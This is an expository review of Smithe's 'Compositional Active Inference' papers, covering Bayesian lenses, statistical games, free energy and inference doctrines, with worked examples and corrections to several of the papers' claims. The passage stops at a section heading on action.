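# Toby St Clere Smithe's "Compositional Active Inference" papers: statistical games and the systems that play them

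## What problem do the papers address, and how do Bayesian updates combine?

*Compositional Active Inference* is the shared title of two mathematical papers by Toby St Clere Smithe about systems, especially brains, that work out the causes of what they observe. Smithe uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes join together. He aims for a theory with fixed rules for combining models of such a system's parts into a model of the whole. He posted the first paper in September 2021, revised it in June 2022, and posted the second in August 2022.

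Active inference is a theory of how living or otherwise adaptive systems keep themselves going. Such a system cannot observe the outside world directly. It has sensory data and a generative model, which describes how outside causes produce those data, and it perceives by running the model in reverse, from data to probable causes. Smithe (2022), in *Compositional Active Inference I*, describes action as the counterpart of perception, in which the system changes the world until the observations it expects come about, instead of changing its beliefs to fit its observations. A talk by Smithe (2021), *Compositional Active Inference*, gives the example of a system that can move around and holds a firm prior belief that the temperature it senses lies in a tolerable range. The system can make belief and observation agree by moving to a place where the belief is true. In the best-known version of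 the theory, due to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, perception and action both lower a single quantity called free energy. Friston's version comes with a broader thesis about adaptive systems, the free energy principle, and people often conflate the two. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) separates them, treating active inference with standard approximation methods and without appeal to the principle.

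Smithe began this work as a doctoral student in computational neuroscience at Oxford, and later also worked at the Topos Institute in Berkeley, California. In the 2021 talk, he said he was dissatisfied with the field's mathematics because it was unclear how one model plugs into another, and research groups kept reinventing each other's concepts. He had already proved the central result, that one can update beliefs about a chain of processes link by link, in *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* (2020), where he credited the computer scientist Jules Hedges with noticing the form that the update takes. He presented the wider programme at MIT in August 2020 as work in progress, in *Active Inference and Compositional Cybernetics*. *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) then attached scores to inference problems and sketched dynamical systems that improve their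 scores. The two *Compositional Active Inference* papers rebuild that sketch at length. The first covers the statistics without time, and *Compositional Active Inference II* (2022) adds the dynamical systems. The first also leaves action to a later instalment, so its mathematics covers only the perception half of the theory.

Links matter here because of how the brain is structured. Circuits in the sensory cortex carry predictions in one direction and corrections in the other, and they stack into hierarchies. If one can invert a layered model by inverting each layer and joining the results, then a stack of local circuits is a sensible way to build a perceiving system. Smithe offers this as an explanation of how the visual cortex is organised. I think it is better read as an argument that such an arrangement *could* work, since experiments would have to show whether the cortex does this.

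### Channels, priors and inversions

A channel is a process that takes an input and returns a probability distribution over outputs. "A faulty machine runs hot with probability 0.9, a sound one with probability 0.2" describes a channel from the machine's condition to its temperature. Write c(y|x) for the probability that the channel c returns y when the input is x. A prior, π, is a probability distribution over the causes, held before an observation. (The papers call any such distribution a state.)

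Two channels join end to end when the outputs of the first are the inputs of the second. To find the probability that "d after c", written d∘c, takes x to z, one averages over everything that could happen in between:

(d∘c)(z|x) = sum over y of d(z|y) · c(y|x)

For finite sets this is matrix multiplication. Composing a prior π with a channel c works the same way and gives the pushforward c∘π, which is the distribution over outputs that someone who believes π should predict.

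Bayes' rule turns a channel round. Write inv(c, π) for the Bayesian inversion of c under the prior π, which is the channel from observations back to causes:

inv(c, π)(x|y) = c(y|x) · π(x) / (c∘π)(y)

A channel has one inversion for each prior, and most of what follows depends on this. Each inversion is itself a channel, which takes an observation and returns a posterior.

The formula breaks down when the predicted probability of y is zero. So the general definition avoids division, and asks only that both directions produce the same joint distribution of cause and observation:

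c(y|x) · π(x) = inv(c, π)(x|y) · (c∘π)(y)

If y has probability zero, both sides are zero whatever the inversion returns at y. Many channels can then satisfy the definition, differing only on observations with probability zero. Two channels are *almost-equal* with respect to a distribution over their inputs when they give the same joint distribution of input and output. Any two inversions of c under π are almost-equal with respect to c∘π, but nothing stronger is true in general.

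An inversion may also fail to exist, because on sufficiently badly behaved infinite spaces there may be no way to choose all the posteriors at once so that they form a channel. This rarely matters in applications, because inversions exist for all standard Borel spaces, a class that includes finite sets and the real line (*Statistical models as natural transformations*, 2026).

In the first paper, Smithe remarks that almost-equality is just equality for finitely supported probability. This is wrong as stated, because it requires every observation to have positive probability. Braithwaite and Hedges give a counterexample with finite sets in their slides *Dependent Bayesian Lenses*. The channel that copies its input, sending x to the pair (x, x), never produces the pair (0, 1). Bayes' rule therefore doesn't determine the posterior at (0, 1), so the channel has many inversions. The error doesn't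 affect Smithe's main theorem, which claims only almost-equality, but the copying channel will cause a problem later.

There are several ways to handle observations with zero predicted probability. One is to require every observation to have positive predicted probability, as *A Fresh Look at Bivariate Binomial Distributions* (2025) does. *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference* (Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe, 2023) instead lets the set of permitted observations depend on the prior, and keeps only those with positive probability. Inversions are then unique whenever this restricted set, called a support, exists. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (Jacobs, Széles and Stein, 2025) allows channels whose probabilities add up to less than one, so that an impossible observation yields no posterior.

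### Bayesian lenses and the main theorem

A category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for composing arrows end to end. The result of composing a chain of arrows must not depend on how the chain is bracketed, and each object must have an identity arrow that changes nothing when composed with another arrow. Spaces of possible outcomes and the channels between them form a category. A functor translates one category into another and preserves identities and composition, so translating a composite gives the same result as translating its pieces and then composing them.

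Bayesian inversion is difficult to treat as a functor because it depends on a prior. Inverting d∘c requires inverting d, which needs a prior over the middle variable that has not been specified. Smithe therefore chooses a target category whose arrows include this dependence on the prior.

A Bayesian lens is a pair: a forward channel c, which predicts, and a backward part c′, which takes a prior and returns a channel from observations to causes. The name comes from databases, where a lens consists of a function that views one field of a record and a function that writes a changed field back. To compose (c, c′) with (d, d′), run the forward channels in order. Then, given a prior π, go back in the opposite order:

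1. Push π forward through c to get the prior c∘π on the middle variable.
2. Use d′ with the prior c∘π to go from the final observation to the middle variable.
3. Use c′ with the prior π to go from the middle variable to the original cause.

Smithe illustrates the order with a cinema. The projector determines the picture on the whole screen, and light from the part in focus reaches the viewer's retina. The viewer's brain first infers that part of the picture from the retinal signal, then uses it to infer the rest.

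The definition does not require c′ to obey Bayes' rule. Smithe calls the lens exact when c′ obeys the rule and approximate when it does not, and he deliberately allows both because real systems mostly approximate. Even exact lenses break one of the usual laws for database lenses. Writing the same entry to a record twice has the same effect as writing it once, whereas a second independent piece of the same evidence should move a belief further.

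Theorem 3.14 of the first paper is the claim that the composition rule for lenses gives the right answer when the pieces are exact:

inv(d∘c, π) = inv(c, π) ∘ inv(d, c∘π)

with equality read as almost-equality with respect to the predicted distribution of the final observation. In words, to invert "d after c" under π, invert d under the pushed-forward prior and then invert c under π.

The proof checks that the right-hand side satisfies the division-free definition. Start with the joint distribution of z and x that the two-step route produces:

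(d∘c∘π)(z) · sum over y of inv(d, c∘π)(y|z) · inv(c, π)(x|y)

Since inv(d, c∘π) is an inversion of d, the probability of z times the posterior on y equals d(z|y) · (c∘π)(y). Substituting gives

sum over y of d(z|y) · (c∘π)(y) · inv(c, π)(x|y)

Applying the same fact to c turns the last two factors into c(y|x) · π(x). The result is (d∘c)(z|x) · π(x), the joint distribution that the forward model produces. So the two-step route is an inversion of d∘c, and any two inversions are almost-equal. Arbitrary choices at impossible values of y don't affect the result, because the factor (c∘π)(y) is zero there.

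Smithe proves the result with diagrams, so it holds in any category where channels can be composed, copied and discarded. The proof is short and I see no gap in it. *Probabilistic morphisms and Bayesian supervised learning* (2025) contains the same composition rule, stated without lenses. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022), Smithe's doctoral thesis, restates the theorem, and Braithwaite and colleagues published a version in conference proceedings. They compare it to the chain rule behind backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Backpropagation also works backwards through a chain of functions, and it evaluates the derivative of each later function at the output of the earlier one. The pushed-forward prior corresponds to that output.

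### A fault, a temperature and an alarm

Suppose a machine has a fault with probability 0.2. A faulty machine runs hot with probability 0.9, and a fault-free one with probability 0.2. An alarm rings with probability 0.8 if the machine is hot and 0.1 if it is cool. If the alarm rings, how likely is a fault?

The direct route is to merge the two channels first. A faulty machine sets off the alarm with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and a sound one does so with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The alarm therefore rings with probability 0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.338, and the probability of a fault given the alarm is 0.146 / 0.338 ≈ 0.432.

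The lens route keeps the channels apart. Pushing the prior forward gives a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34 that the machine is hot. With that as the prior on temperature, the alarm raises the probability of "hot" to 0.272 / 0.338 = 0.805. Inverting the first channel gives a probability of a fault of 0.18 / 0.34 = 0.529 if the machine is hot and 0.02 / 0.66 = 0.030 if it is cool. Averaging these,

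0.805 × 0.529 + 0.195 × 0.030 = 0.432

as the theorem requires.

Suppose whoever handles the alarm ignores the prior from upstream and treats hot and cool as equally likely. The alarm then gives a probability of 0.889 for "hot", and the final answer comes out at 0.474. Each step applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the second channel got the wrong prior. So the inversions are local only in the sense that each part can do its own updating if it receives predictions passed forward as well as observations passed back.

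The predictions also have to be computed. Here a pushforward takes two multiplications and a sum, but for large models Smithe and Perin (2025), in *AutoBayes*, consider it about as hard to compute as exact inversion, and they expect practical systems to approximate both. An engineer can use the theorem to divide up the work, but it does not make an intractable inference tractable.

### Lenses side by side

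Processes can also run in parallel, as when two sensors each read their own quantity. In the forward direction, each channel acts on its own input. In the backward direction, the prior is a joint distribution over both causes. Smithe's rule (Propositions 3.4 and 3.11 of the first paper) splits this prior into its marginals, the separate distributions of each cause. It then inverts each channel under its own marginal and multiplies the two posteriors, which discards any correlation between the causes.

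Take two fair bits that always agree: both are 1 or both are 0, with probability one half each. Each sensor reports its own bit correctly with probability 0.8, and both report 1. The exact probability that both bits are 1 is

0.5 × 0.64 / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.94

The parallel lens sees two unrelated fair bits, gives each a probability of 0.8 of being 1, and multiplies.

| Bits | Exact posterior | Parallel lens |
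|---|---|---|
| both 1 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| first 1, second 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| first 0, second 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| both 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

So about a third of the probability goes to pairs that the prior excluded. The error is larger when the sensors disagree. If the first reports 1 and the second reports 0, the parallel lens assigns probability 0.64 to the first bit being 1 and the second being 0, even though the two bits cannot differ.

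The same structure arises in the ordinary case of two sensors that look at *one* bit, where the bit is copied and each copy goes to a sensor. If we compose the exact lens for copying with the parallel lens for the sensors, the backward pass gives the inversion of the copying channel a pair of unequal bits with probability 0.32. Bayes' rule leaves the inversion arbitrary for such pairs, and depending on the choice, the composite assigns the bit a probability of being 1 anywhere from 0.64 to 0.96. This is consistent with Theorem 3.14, which assumes that each lens in the chain is exact. A parallel pair of exact lenses is exact when the causes are independent, but may not be otherwise.

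Braithwaite and colleagues address this only partly. They note that inversion is a "lax" functor with respect to parallel composition, which means it preserves side-by-side structure only up to a comparison that need not be an equality, but they do not discuss the lost correlations. Braithwaite and Hedges explain the laxness in their slides by noting that the support of a joint distribution is generally smaller than the product of the separate supports. For the two bits, the joint support has two pairs, while the product has four. Restricting inversions to supports does at least reveal the mistake with copying, because the inversion of the copying channel then accepts only equal pairs, so the parallel lens cannot be composed with it.

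Smithe and Perin acknowledge this most clearly. They call parallel inversion "lossy" and give the marginals as the reason, but they keep the marginal rule. They add in one line that mutual information (the amount that one variable reveals about another) measures the laxness when uncertainty is scored by Shannon entropy. One can calculate this for the bits. Averaged over all possible readings, the exact posterior has 0.54 bits of entropy and the parallel one has 1.44. The gap of 0.90 bits is the mutual information between the causes, which is 1 bit and which the lens discards, minus the 0.10 bits between the readings.

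The problem can be fixed by no longer treating the sensors separately. *Bayesian Filters via the Stochastic Category* (2026) lets a prior depend on a parameter, which can be an earlier observation, and proves that the posterior after one observation can serve as the prior for the next. In the two-bit example, the first reading raises the probability of "both 1" from 0.5 to 0.8, and the second raises it to 0.94, which matches the exact answer. Jacobs and colleagues instead use diagrams in which a box marks the part of a joint distribution that still needs normalising. The box can be split in two when the processes inside it are independent. A correlated prior makes the two sensors dependent, so the box can't be split and the correlation is kept. Both methods require the update for the second bit to use the first sensor's reading.

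## How does an inference objective become a statistical game?

Exact inversion takes too much computation in a large model, so real systems use lenses whose backward channel only approximates Bayes' rule. The quality of the approximation depends on the setting. An inspector who blames a fault for every hot reading does well in a factory full of broken machines but badly in one full of new machines. In the first *Compositional Active Inference* paper, Smithe therefore defines a statistical game as a Bayesian lens paired with a function that scores the lens in each setting.

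### Contexts and fitness functions

Smithe calls the setting a context. He takes the idea from compositional game theory, which assembles economic games out of "open" games that leave the surrounding players unspecified. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain*, he recalls realising at a 2018 workshop that open games share an abstract structure with predictive coding, a theory of how brain circuits handle prediction errors. A context is "everything required to make an open system closed". For ordinary probability channels it has two parts:

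- a prior π over the causes
- a continuation k, which takes the distribution that the lens predicts and returns a distribution over observations

The continuation is the environment's reply. In an economic game the reply depends on what the player does, because other players react. An alarm doesn't care what anyone predicted, so a continuation that always returns "alarm" describes someone who has just heard it ring. (Proposition 4.2 of the paper prints the continuation backwards, from observations to predictions. The later definitions have it the right way round, and the slip is harmless in the main examples, where predictions and observations have the same type.)

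A fitness function takes a context and returns a number. Smithe uses the word "fitness" even for scores that are lower for better lenses. He describes the games as having two players, the system and its context, and compares the contexts relevant to a system with its ecological niche.

### Scoring the parts of a chain

Suppose c leads from causes to a middle variable, d leads from the middle variable to observations, and the whole chain has the context (π, k). To score c and d separately, one needs a context for each:

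1. The context for d consists of the prior c∘π and the original continuation k.
2. The context for c has the prior π and a longer continuation. This takes a predicted distribution ρ over the middle variable, pushes it through d, gets the environment's reply from k, and uses d′ with the prior ρ to carry the reply back to the middle variable.

The chain's score is the sum of the scores of c and d, each in its own context. The identity lens scores zero. Statistical games then form a category, because the local contexts are the same however one brackets a longer chain.

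In the fault model of the previous section, c leads from the machine's condition to its temperature, and d from the temperature to the alarm. If the alarm rings and d′ is exact, c receives a "reading" that is hot with probability 0.805 and cool with probability 0.195. The score of c treats this reading as data, although the other layer inferred it and nobody measured the temperature. This causes a problem discussed below.

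Lenses in parallel require a more general context, because information flows past each lens while the other runs. Smithe adds a pair of spaces, called the residual, to hold this information. To score one of two parallel lenses, he runs the other and moves its output into the residual. He then adds the two scores, as he does for lenses in a chain.

### The example games

The simplest example is maximum likelihood. The lens has no causes to infer, and its forward part is a distribution π over observations. Its score is the average of f(π(y)) over the observations y that the continuation returns, where f is an increasing function. A good π makes this score large. Smithe first uses the probability π(y) itself, then notes that f is typically the logarithm.

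The best strategy depends on whether the game scores the average probability or the average log-probability. Suppose a machine runs hot on 70% of days and π gives "hot" the probability p. The average probability, 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), is largest at p = 1, so the best strategy is to predict "hot" with certainty every day. The average log-probability is largest at p = 0.7. Only the logarithmic game matches maximum likelihood as statisticians use the term, because the log-probability of many independent observations is the sum of their separate log-probabilities.

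The second game scores inference. Let q be the distribution over causes that the backward channel returns for the prior π and the observation y. Let D measure the divergence between two distributions, with D = 0 only when they are equal. The score is the average over y of

D(q, inv(c, π)(·|y))

and a good lens makes it small. The usual choice of D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy:

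KL(q, p) = sum over x of q(x) · ln(q(x) / p(x))

This game is impractical because computing its score requires the exact posterior, and if that were feasible to compute, there would be no reason to approximate it.

The third game avoids the exact posterior by scoring free energy:

F(y) = average over x from q of −ln c(y|x), plus D(q, π)

A good lens makes F small. The first term of F is large when the guessed causes explain the observation badly, and the second is large when the guess is far from the prior. Smithe calls this an autoencoder game, after neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data.

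The fourth, generalized Bayesian inference, replaces −ln c(y|x) with any function l(y, x) that penalises a bad match between cause and observation. The free-energy game is the case where l(y, x) is −ln c(y|x). Smithe takes generalized Bayesian inference from the statisticians Jeremias Knoblauch, Jack Jewson and Theodoros Damoulas.

### What free energy measures

When D is the KL divergence, the two terms of F combine into

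F(y) = sum over x of q(x) · ln( q(x) / (c(y|x) · π(x)) )

By Bayes' rule, c(y|x) · π(x) equals inv(c, π)(x|y) · (c∘π)(y). Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

F(y) = KL(q, inv(c, π)(·|y)) − ln (c∘π)(y)

The evidence is the probability (c∘π)(y) that the model assigns to the observation y. Its negative logarithm, the surprise, is large when that probability is low.

In the fault model, suppose "hot" is observed directly and the backward channel always returns 50/50. The definition gives 0.8574 for the bad-match term and 0.2231 for the divergence from the prior, a total of 1.0805. The second formula gives the same total by adding the guess's KL divergence from the exact posterior to the surprise. The exact posterior probability of a fault is 0.529, so the divergence is only 0.0017. The model assigns "hot" a probability of 0.34, so the surprise is −ln 0.34 = 1.0788. Almost all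 of the free energy is therefore surprise, which a better guess cannot reduce.

Smithe says that the log-evidence is always negative, and concludes that free energy is an upper bound on the KL divergence. Both claims hold for probabilities but can fail for densities, which can exceed 1. If a thermometer's predicted readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the density at the mean is about 3.99 and the surprise there is −1.38. Free energy is then 1.38 below the KL divergence, and a good enough guess makes it negative. Free energy is still an upper bound on the surprise, because KL divergence is never negative. Smithe and Perin make the same mistake in *AutoBayes* when they define free energy as a function with nonnegative values.

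With a fixed forward channel the surprise is constant, so lowering free energy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. This stops being true if the forward channel can change. If the guess stays at 50/50 but the model's probability that a sound machine runs hot goes from 0.2 to 0.5, free energy falls from 1.081 to 0.622, while the KL divergence rises from 0.002 to 0.078. Smithe acknowledges this possibility in a footnote.

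Free energy has fallen by 0.458 here and surprise by 0.534, which contradicts another remark in the paper, that the free-energy game equals a maximum log-likelihood game up to a constant if only the forward channel varies. The two amounts differ by the change in KL divergence, which also depends on the forward channel.

### Do the scores of two layers add up?

The score of a composite game is defined as the sum of its parts' scores. This sum need not equal the score computed directly for the whole chain, and for free energy it does not.

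Suppose the alarm rings and both inversions are exact. Every KL divergence is then zero, so each free energy equals a surprise. For the alarm layer it is −ln 0.338 = 1.085. The temperature layer has a surprise of 1.079 for "hot" and 0.416 for "cool", which average to 0.949 under the probabilities 0.805 and 0.195. The two layers' free energies add up to 2.034, but the free energy of the whole chain is the surprise of the alarm, 1.085. The extra 0.949 is the average surprise of the temperature, which was not observed.

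Adding a relay that passes the temperature on unchanged raises the total by another 0.949, to 2.983. The category's identity game scores zero, so the free-energy formula does not match it even for a relay that changes nothing.

The surplus depends on the backward channel, so it moves the optimum. If we keep the temperature layer exact and choose the alarm layer's belief about the temperature to minimise the total, the prior on temperature counts twice, once in the alarm layer's free energy and once in the surplus. The minimising probability of "hot" is therefore proportional to 0.8 × 0.34² and that of "cool" to 0.1 × 0.66², which makes "hot" 0.680 instead of 0.805. The probability of a fault becomes 0.370 instead of 0.432. If the alarm layer minimises only its own free energy, both probabilities are correct.

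In Remark 4.17, Smithe does warn about double-counting, but his concern is that a fitness function might depend on the residual, so that adding local scores would count shared parts of the residual twice. He assumes this does not happen and leaves correlated scores to future work. The chain above has no residual, and its double-counting comes from the free energy itself.

KL divergences behave better. They obey a chain rule:

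KL of the chain = KL of d′ from exact + average over y from d′ of (KL of c′ from exact)

However, this holds only if the left-hand side compares joint posteriors over the cause *and* the middle variable. For example, the alarm handler from the previous section ignored the prior and put the probability of "hot" at 0.889. The KL divergence is 0.0258 for the alarm layer and zero for the temperature layer, which matches the divergence of 0.0258 between the joint posteriors over fault and temperature. Comparing only the probabilities of a fault, 0.474 against 0.432, gives a divergence of only 0.0036.

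Discarding a variable never increases KL divergence, so the sum is an upper bound on the error in the final answer. In the first paper, Smithe says that composing approximate inversions gives approximately the exact inversion of the whole, but he doesn't say how the errors accumulate. The bound shows that they at most add up, provided that one averages over the middle values that the approximate channel d′ returns. A layer that is badly wrong about values d′ rarely returns therefore adds little to the total.

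### Smithe's later versions

*Polynomial Life* (November 2022) still uses the original games, with contexts and continuations. In his thesis, Smithe rebuilds the games without continuations and calls the old notion of context "unnecessary" for statistical games. A score, which he now calls a loss, depends only on a prior and an observation. The loss of a chain is the loss of d under the pushed-forward prior, plus the average loss of c over the middle values that d′ returns.

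Smithe also changes how channels compose. Ordinary composition averages over the middle variable and discards it. His "copy-composition" copies that variable, passes one copy to the next channel, d, and keeps the other. Inverting such a chain gives a joint posterior, as the chain rule requires.

This lets him separate the two kinds of score. Relative entropy gives what he calls a strict loss model, in which the loss of a chain always equals the combined losses of its parts. The surprise gives only a lax one, and he writes out the surplus in his proof as the average surprise of the middle variable. Free energy is the sum of the two losses, so it is lax with the same surplus. In a shorter version, *Approximate Inference via Fibrations of Statistical Games*, Smithe (2023) notes that the rule for combining losses resembles the Bellman equation of reinforcement learning, which adds an immediate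 reward to the expected value of what follows.

The label "lax" is less well supported here than Smithe's proof suggests. Two losses are compared by taking their difference, which must itself be an allowed loss. If losses may be negative, any two finite losses have an allowed difference, so laxness rules out almost nothing. If losses cannot be negative, as in the setting Smithe uses for his examples, laxness requires the total over the parts to be at least the loss of the whole. This holds for chains of two or more layers when the observations are discrete. But the definition also covers the chain with no layers. Its total is zero, so the identity lens must have a loss of at most zero. The identity lens's free energy is the surprise of whatever it relays, which is 1.079 for "hot", so the requirement fails. In his proof for the surprise, Smithe checks composition but not this case. The formula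 for the surplus is unaffected.

In *AutoBayes*, Smithe and Perin remove the surplus instead of recording it. They write that the earlier definitions of a statistical game, including the thesis's, do not compose well because they do not separate energy from entropy. Each layer now has an energy, typically −ln c(y|x), and an entropy, which measures the spread of its posterior. The layer's loss is its average energy minus its entropy. The prior is a separate game at the start of the chain, so its term, −ln π(x), appears once rather than in every layer.

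When the alarm rings and the inversions are exact, the alarm layer scores 0.1354, the temperature layer 0.1273 and the prior 0.8220. These sum to 1.0847, the free energy of the whole chain.

The correction removes the prior term from the alarm layer's own loss. That loss is then smallest when "hot" has probability 0.889, the answer of the handler who ignored the prior, whereas the correct value is 0.805. The table gives the probability of "hot" that minimises each score after the alarm, with the temperature layer kept exact.

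| Score | Alarm layer's score alone | Total over the chain |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Free energy, original games | 0.805 | 0.680 |
| Free energy, *AutoBayes* | 0.889 | 0.805 |

KL divergence is right in both columns, but computing it requires the exact posterior. Smithe and Perin say that optimising a complex model reduces to optimising its parts, as long as priors and posteriors pass correctly between them. In this example, optimising the alarm layer also requires knowing how the rest of the chain would score each temperature. This is consistent with their own observation that a layer's parameters can affect its neighbour's loss, and that the separate gradients do not in general combine into the gradient of the total.

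## How is a running system attached to a statistical model?

A statistical game scores a lens, but it doesn't specify how a system could acquire a good one. A brain has a state, such as the activity of its neurons, that changes as signals arrive. In the second *Compositional Active Inference* paper, Smithe looks for a rule that turns each statistical model into a dynamical system that performs inference on it, so that joining two models corresponds to joining their systems. In his conference slides *Polynomial Life and the Structure of Adaptive Systems*, Smithe (2021) admitted that his first attempt at this had "unsatisfactory notions" of both dynamics and action.

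### Interfaces and the systems behind them

An interface lists the configurations that a system can show, with the inputs it can receive in each. Smithe gives the example of an eye, which can perceive only when its lid is open. Suppose an open eye receives "bright" or "dark", and a shut eye only ever receives "nothing". One can write this interface as a polynomial:

y² + y

Each term stands for a configuration, and its exponent is the number of possible inputs. The shut eye needs one uninformative input because a system with no possible input could not take its next step. Two eyes side by side have the interface y⁴ + 2y² + y, with four joint signals when both are open, two when only one is open, and one when both are shut.

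Smithe compares a polynomial to a "Markov blanket", the active inference literature's term for the boundary between a system and its surroundings. Wiring one interface into another means translating configurations outward and inputs inward. The inward translation may be random, because a system rarely perceives everything around it.

An open dynamical system on an interface has three parts:

- a set of states
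- an output map, which gives the configuration that the system shows in each state
- an update map, which takes a state, a length of time and an input, and returns a new state or a distribution over new states

For example, an eye might be open when rested and shut when tired. Bright light tires a rested eye, darkness leaves it rested, and a tired eye recovers in one step. In constant bright light this eye alternates between open and shut, and in darkness it stays open. Smithe's companion paper, *Open Dynamical Systems as Coalgebras for Polynomial Functors* (2022), fits differential equations and several kinds of random process into the same format.

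The update map must also be consistent over time when the surroundings are fixed by choosing one input for each configuration. Running the system for no time must then change nothing, and running it for time t and then for time s must give the same result as running it for t + s.

As written, this condition excludes some very simple systems. One example is an eye that is always open, can look left or right, and turns whenever it sees darkness. If it starts on the left, it is on the right after two steps only if the left was dark and the right was bright. The outcome depends on two inputs, but the update map for a two-step run accepts only one, so no such map can satisfy the condition. In discrete time, specifying a single step and repeating it avoids the problem. Smithe identifies discrete-time systems with one-step rules in his slides, and the inference systems he builds in the second paper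 have this form.

### A state that selects a lens

To connect dynamics with inference, Smithe uses an interface whose configurations are Bayesian lenses (Definition 3.8). In every configuration, the input is a pair: a prior over the causes and an observation. A system on this interface is a hierarchical inference system. Proposition 3.16 unpacks it into a set of states and three maps:

- The forward output map takes a state and a cause, and returns a predicted distribution over observations.
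- The backward output map takes a state, a prior and an observation, and returns a distribution over causes.
- The update map takes a state, a prior and an observation, and returns a distribution over new states.

The state selects a lens, and the incoming priors and observations change the state. In a stack of two layers, c followed by d, signals travel as they do in a chain of lenses. Given a prior π and an observation z, layer d receives the prior c∘π and sends an inferred middle value y back to c. Both layers then update their states simultaneously, c using π and y, and d using c∘π and z.

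Each layer works with the other's lens from before the update, so an improvement in d affects c only at the next step.

In the fault model, for example, suppose the alarm layer is exact and unchanging. The state of the temperature layer is the probability of a fault that it currently reports, and it moves halfway towards the exact posterior at each step. The prior stays at 0.2 and the alarm keeps ringing. At each step the alarm layer sends back "hot" with probability 0.805 or "cool" with probability 0.195, and the temperature layer moves towards 0.529 for hot or 0.030 for cool. If it starts at 0.2, its average over many runs goes to 0.316, 0.374 and 0.403 over the first three steps, and approaches the correct answer, 0.432. A single run never settles, because each step draws a new temperature, and its long-run standard deviation is about 0.11.

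Systems can also run in parallel. Each then receives only its own marginal of the prior, so the dynamics lose the same correlations as parallel lenses do.

### Does the order of joining matter?

Smithe states that hierarchical inference systems form a monoidal bicategory (Definition 3.15). In a bicategory, two ways of bracketing a chain of systems need only be equivalent, not equal. He needs this because joining systems pairs their states, and ((a, b), c) is not identical to (a, (b, c)). "Monoidal" means that systems can also run side by side.

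Smithe doesn't prove the claim, but lists facts from which it should follow. One is that the rule for stacking systems is "appropriately associative", but this is false when the backward channels are random.

Suppose a model has three layers, f, g and h, and the variable between f and g is a fair bit. Layer g relays the bit unchanged, and h is a sensor whose output does not depend on the bit. The exact inversion of h is then a coin toss, and the exact inversion of g passes the result back. Suppose also that f and g each store the last value they received.

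- If one joins f to g first and then adds h, a single toss goes to g, which relays it to f. The two stored bits always agree.
- If one joins g to h first and then adds f, the stacking rule makes one toss for g and a separate toss for f. The stored bits agree only half the time.

No relabelling of states makes these two systems equivalent. Each layer receives the right distribution in both, and only the correlation between layers differs. The problem disappears if the backward channels are deterministic. Otherwise, a modeller can draw each inferred value once and use that draw everywhere, as in the first bracketing.

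### From continuous to discrete time

Many systems are described by differential equations. Smithe defines a differential system like a dynamical one, except that the state and inputs determine a velocity instead of a new state. Integrating the equation for k units of time converts the system exactly into one with steps of length k. Euler's method is a simpler approximation that adds k times the current velocity to the current state at each step.

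For dx/dt = −x, the two routes multiply x by these factors at each step:

| Step length | Exact flow | Simple scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.082 | −1.5 |

With a step of 2.5, the simple scheme takes x from 1 to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375, and diverges. For this equation, it converges only if the step is less than 2. Smithe notes that the neuroscience literature typically uses the simple scheme, with k as a learning rate. He recommends a small enough k or a more sophisticated method.

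Smithe treats the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and computation. Only the simple scheme preserves composition, although Corollary 3.25 states that both do. Suppose the state y of layer d follows an observation fixed at 0, so dy/dt = −y, and the state x of layer c follows the value that d sends back, so dx/dt = y − x. Start with x = 0 and y = 1, and take a step of 0.5. Integrating the joined system gives x = 0.303. Integrating each layer separately and then joining them gives x = 0.393, because c's input is held at 1 for the whole step. The simple scheme gives x = 0.5 whether the layers are joined before or after discretizing. It is less accurate here, but it lets one discretize each layer separately.

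The continuous-time construction also assumes compact state spaces, which guarantees that solutions exist for all time. The simple scheme is for Euclidean space, which isn't compact, so solutions may not exist for all time. For instance, the solution of dx/dt = x² that starts at 1 becomes infinite at time 1.

### What a doctrine is

Models often have adjustable parameters, such as the probability that a faulty machine runs hot. In the first paper, Smithe treats a parameter as another cause, so a lens needs a joint prior over parameters and causes. In the second, Smithe prefers external parameterization, in which a rule assigns a channel to each parameter in a space (Definition 4.2). Joining two such channels end to end pairs their parameters. Inference does not change the parameters, which are adjusted by a separate, usually slower process.

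A hierarchical inference system has a similar structure, consisting of a lens parameterized by the system's state and a rule that produces the next state. Smithe's *approximate inference doctrine* is a functor that assigns such a system to each channel in a category of externally parameterized channels (Definition 4.1). Because it is a functor, the system for d∘c is equivalent to the systems for c and d joined end to end, and an identity channel becomes a system that only relays signals.

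A doctrine lets a modeller derive the dynamics once for each kind of layer and then compose them, so a model with twenty layers of three kinds needs only three derivations. Without a doctrine, the modeller writes down the joint distribution of the whole model, derives equations of motion from it, and has to start again when the model changes. Smithe's examples, the Laplace and Hebb-Laplace doctrines, cover models with Gaussian noise.

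Definition 4.1 doesn't require the resulting systems to do inference well. Suppose a category contains identity channels and some noisy channels, and no chain of noisy channels composes to an identity. One can then assign to each noisy channel a single-state system that predicts correctly but ignores every observation and returns the prior. Two of these systems in a row also return the prior, so the assignment respects composition and is a doctrine. One has to show separately that a doctrine's systems reduce some loss, and Smithe argues this for his two examples by deriving them from gradient descent.

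In *Polynomial Life*, Smithe defines a doctrine on statistical games instead of channels, again without requiring the score to improve. He writes that many standard approximation methods, including variational Bayes and particle filtering, give rise to doctrines, and that this typically follows from the theorem that Bayesian inversions compose. But that theorem is about exact lenses, so each approximate method would need its own argument.

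### Action as a change of configuration

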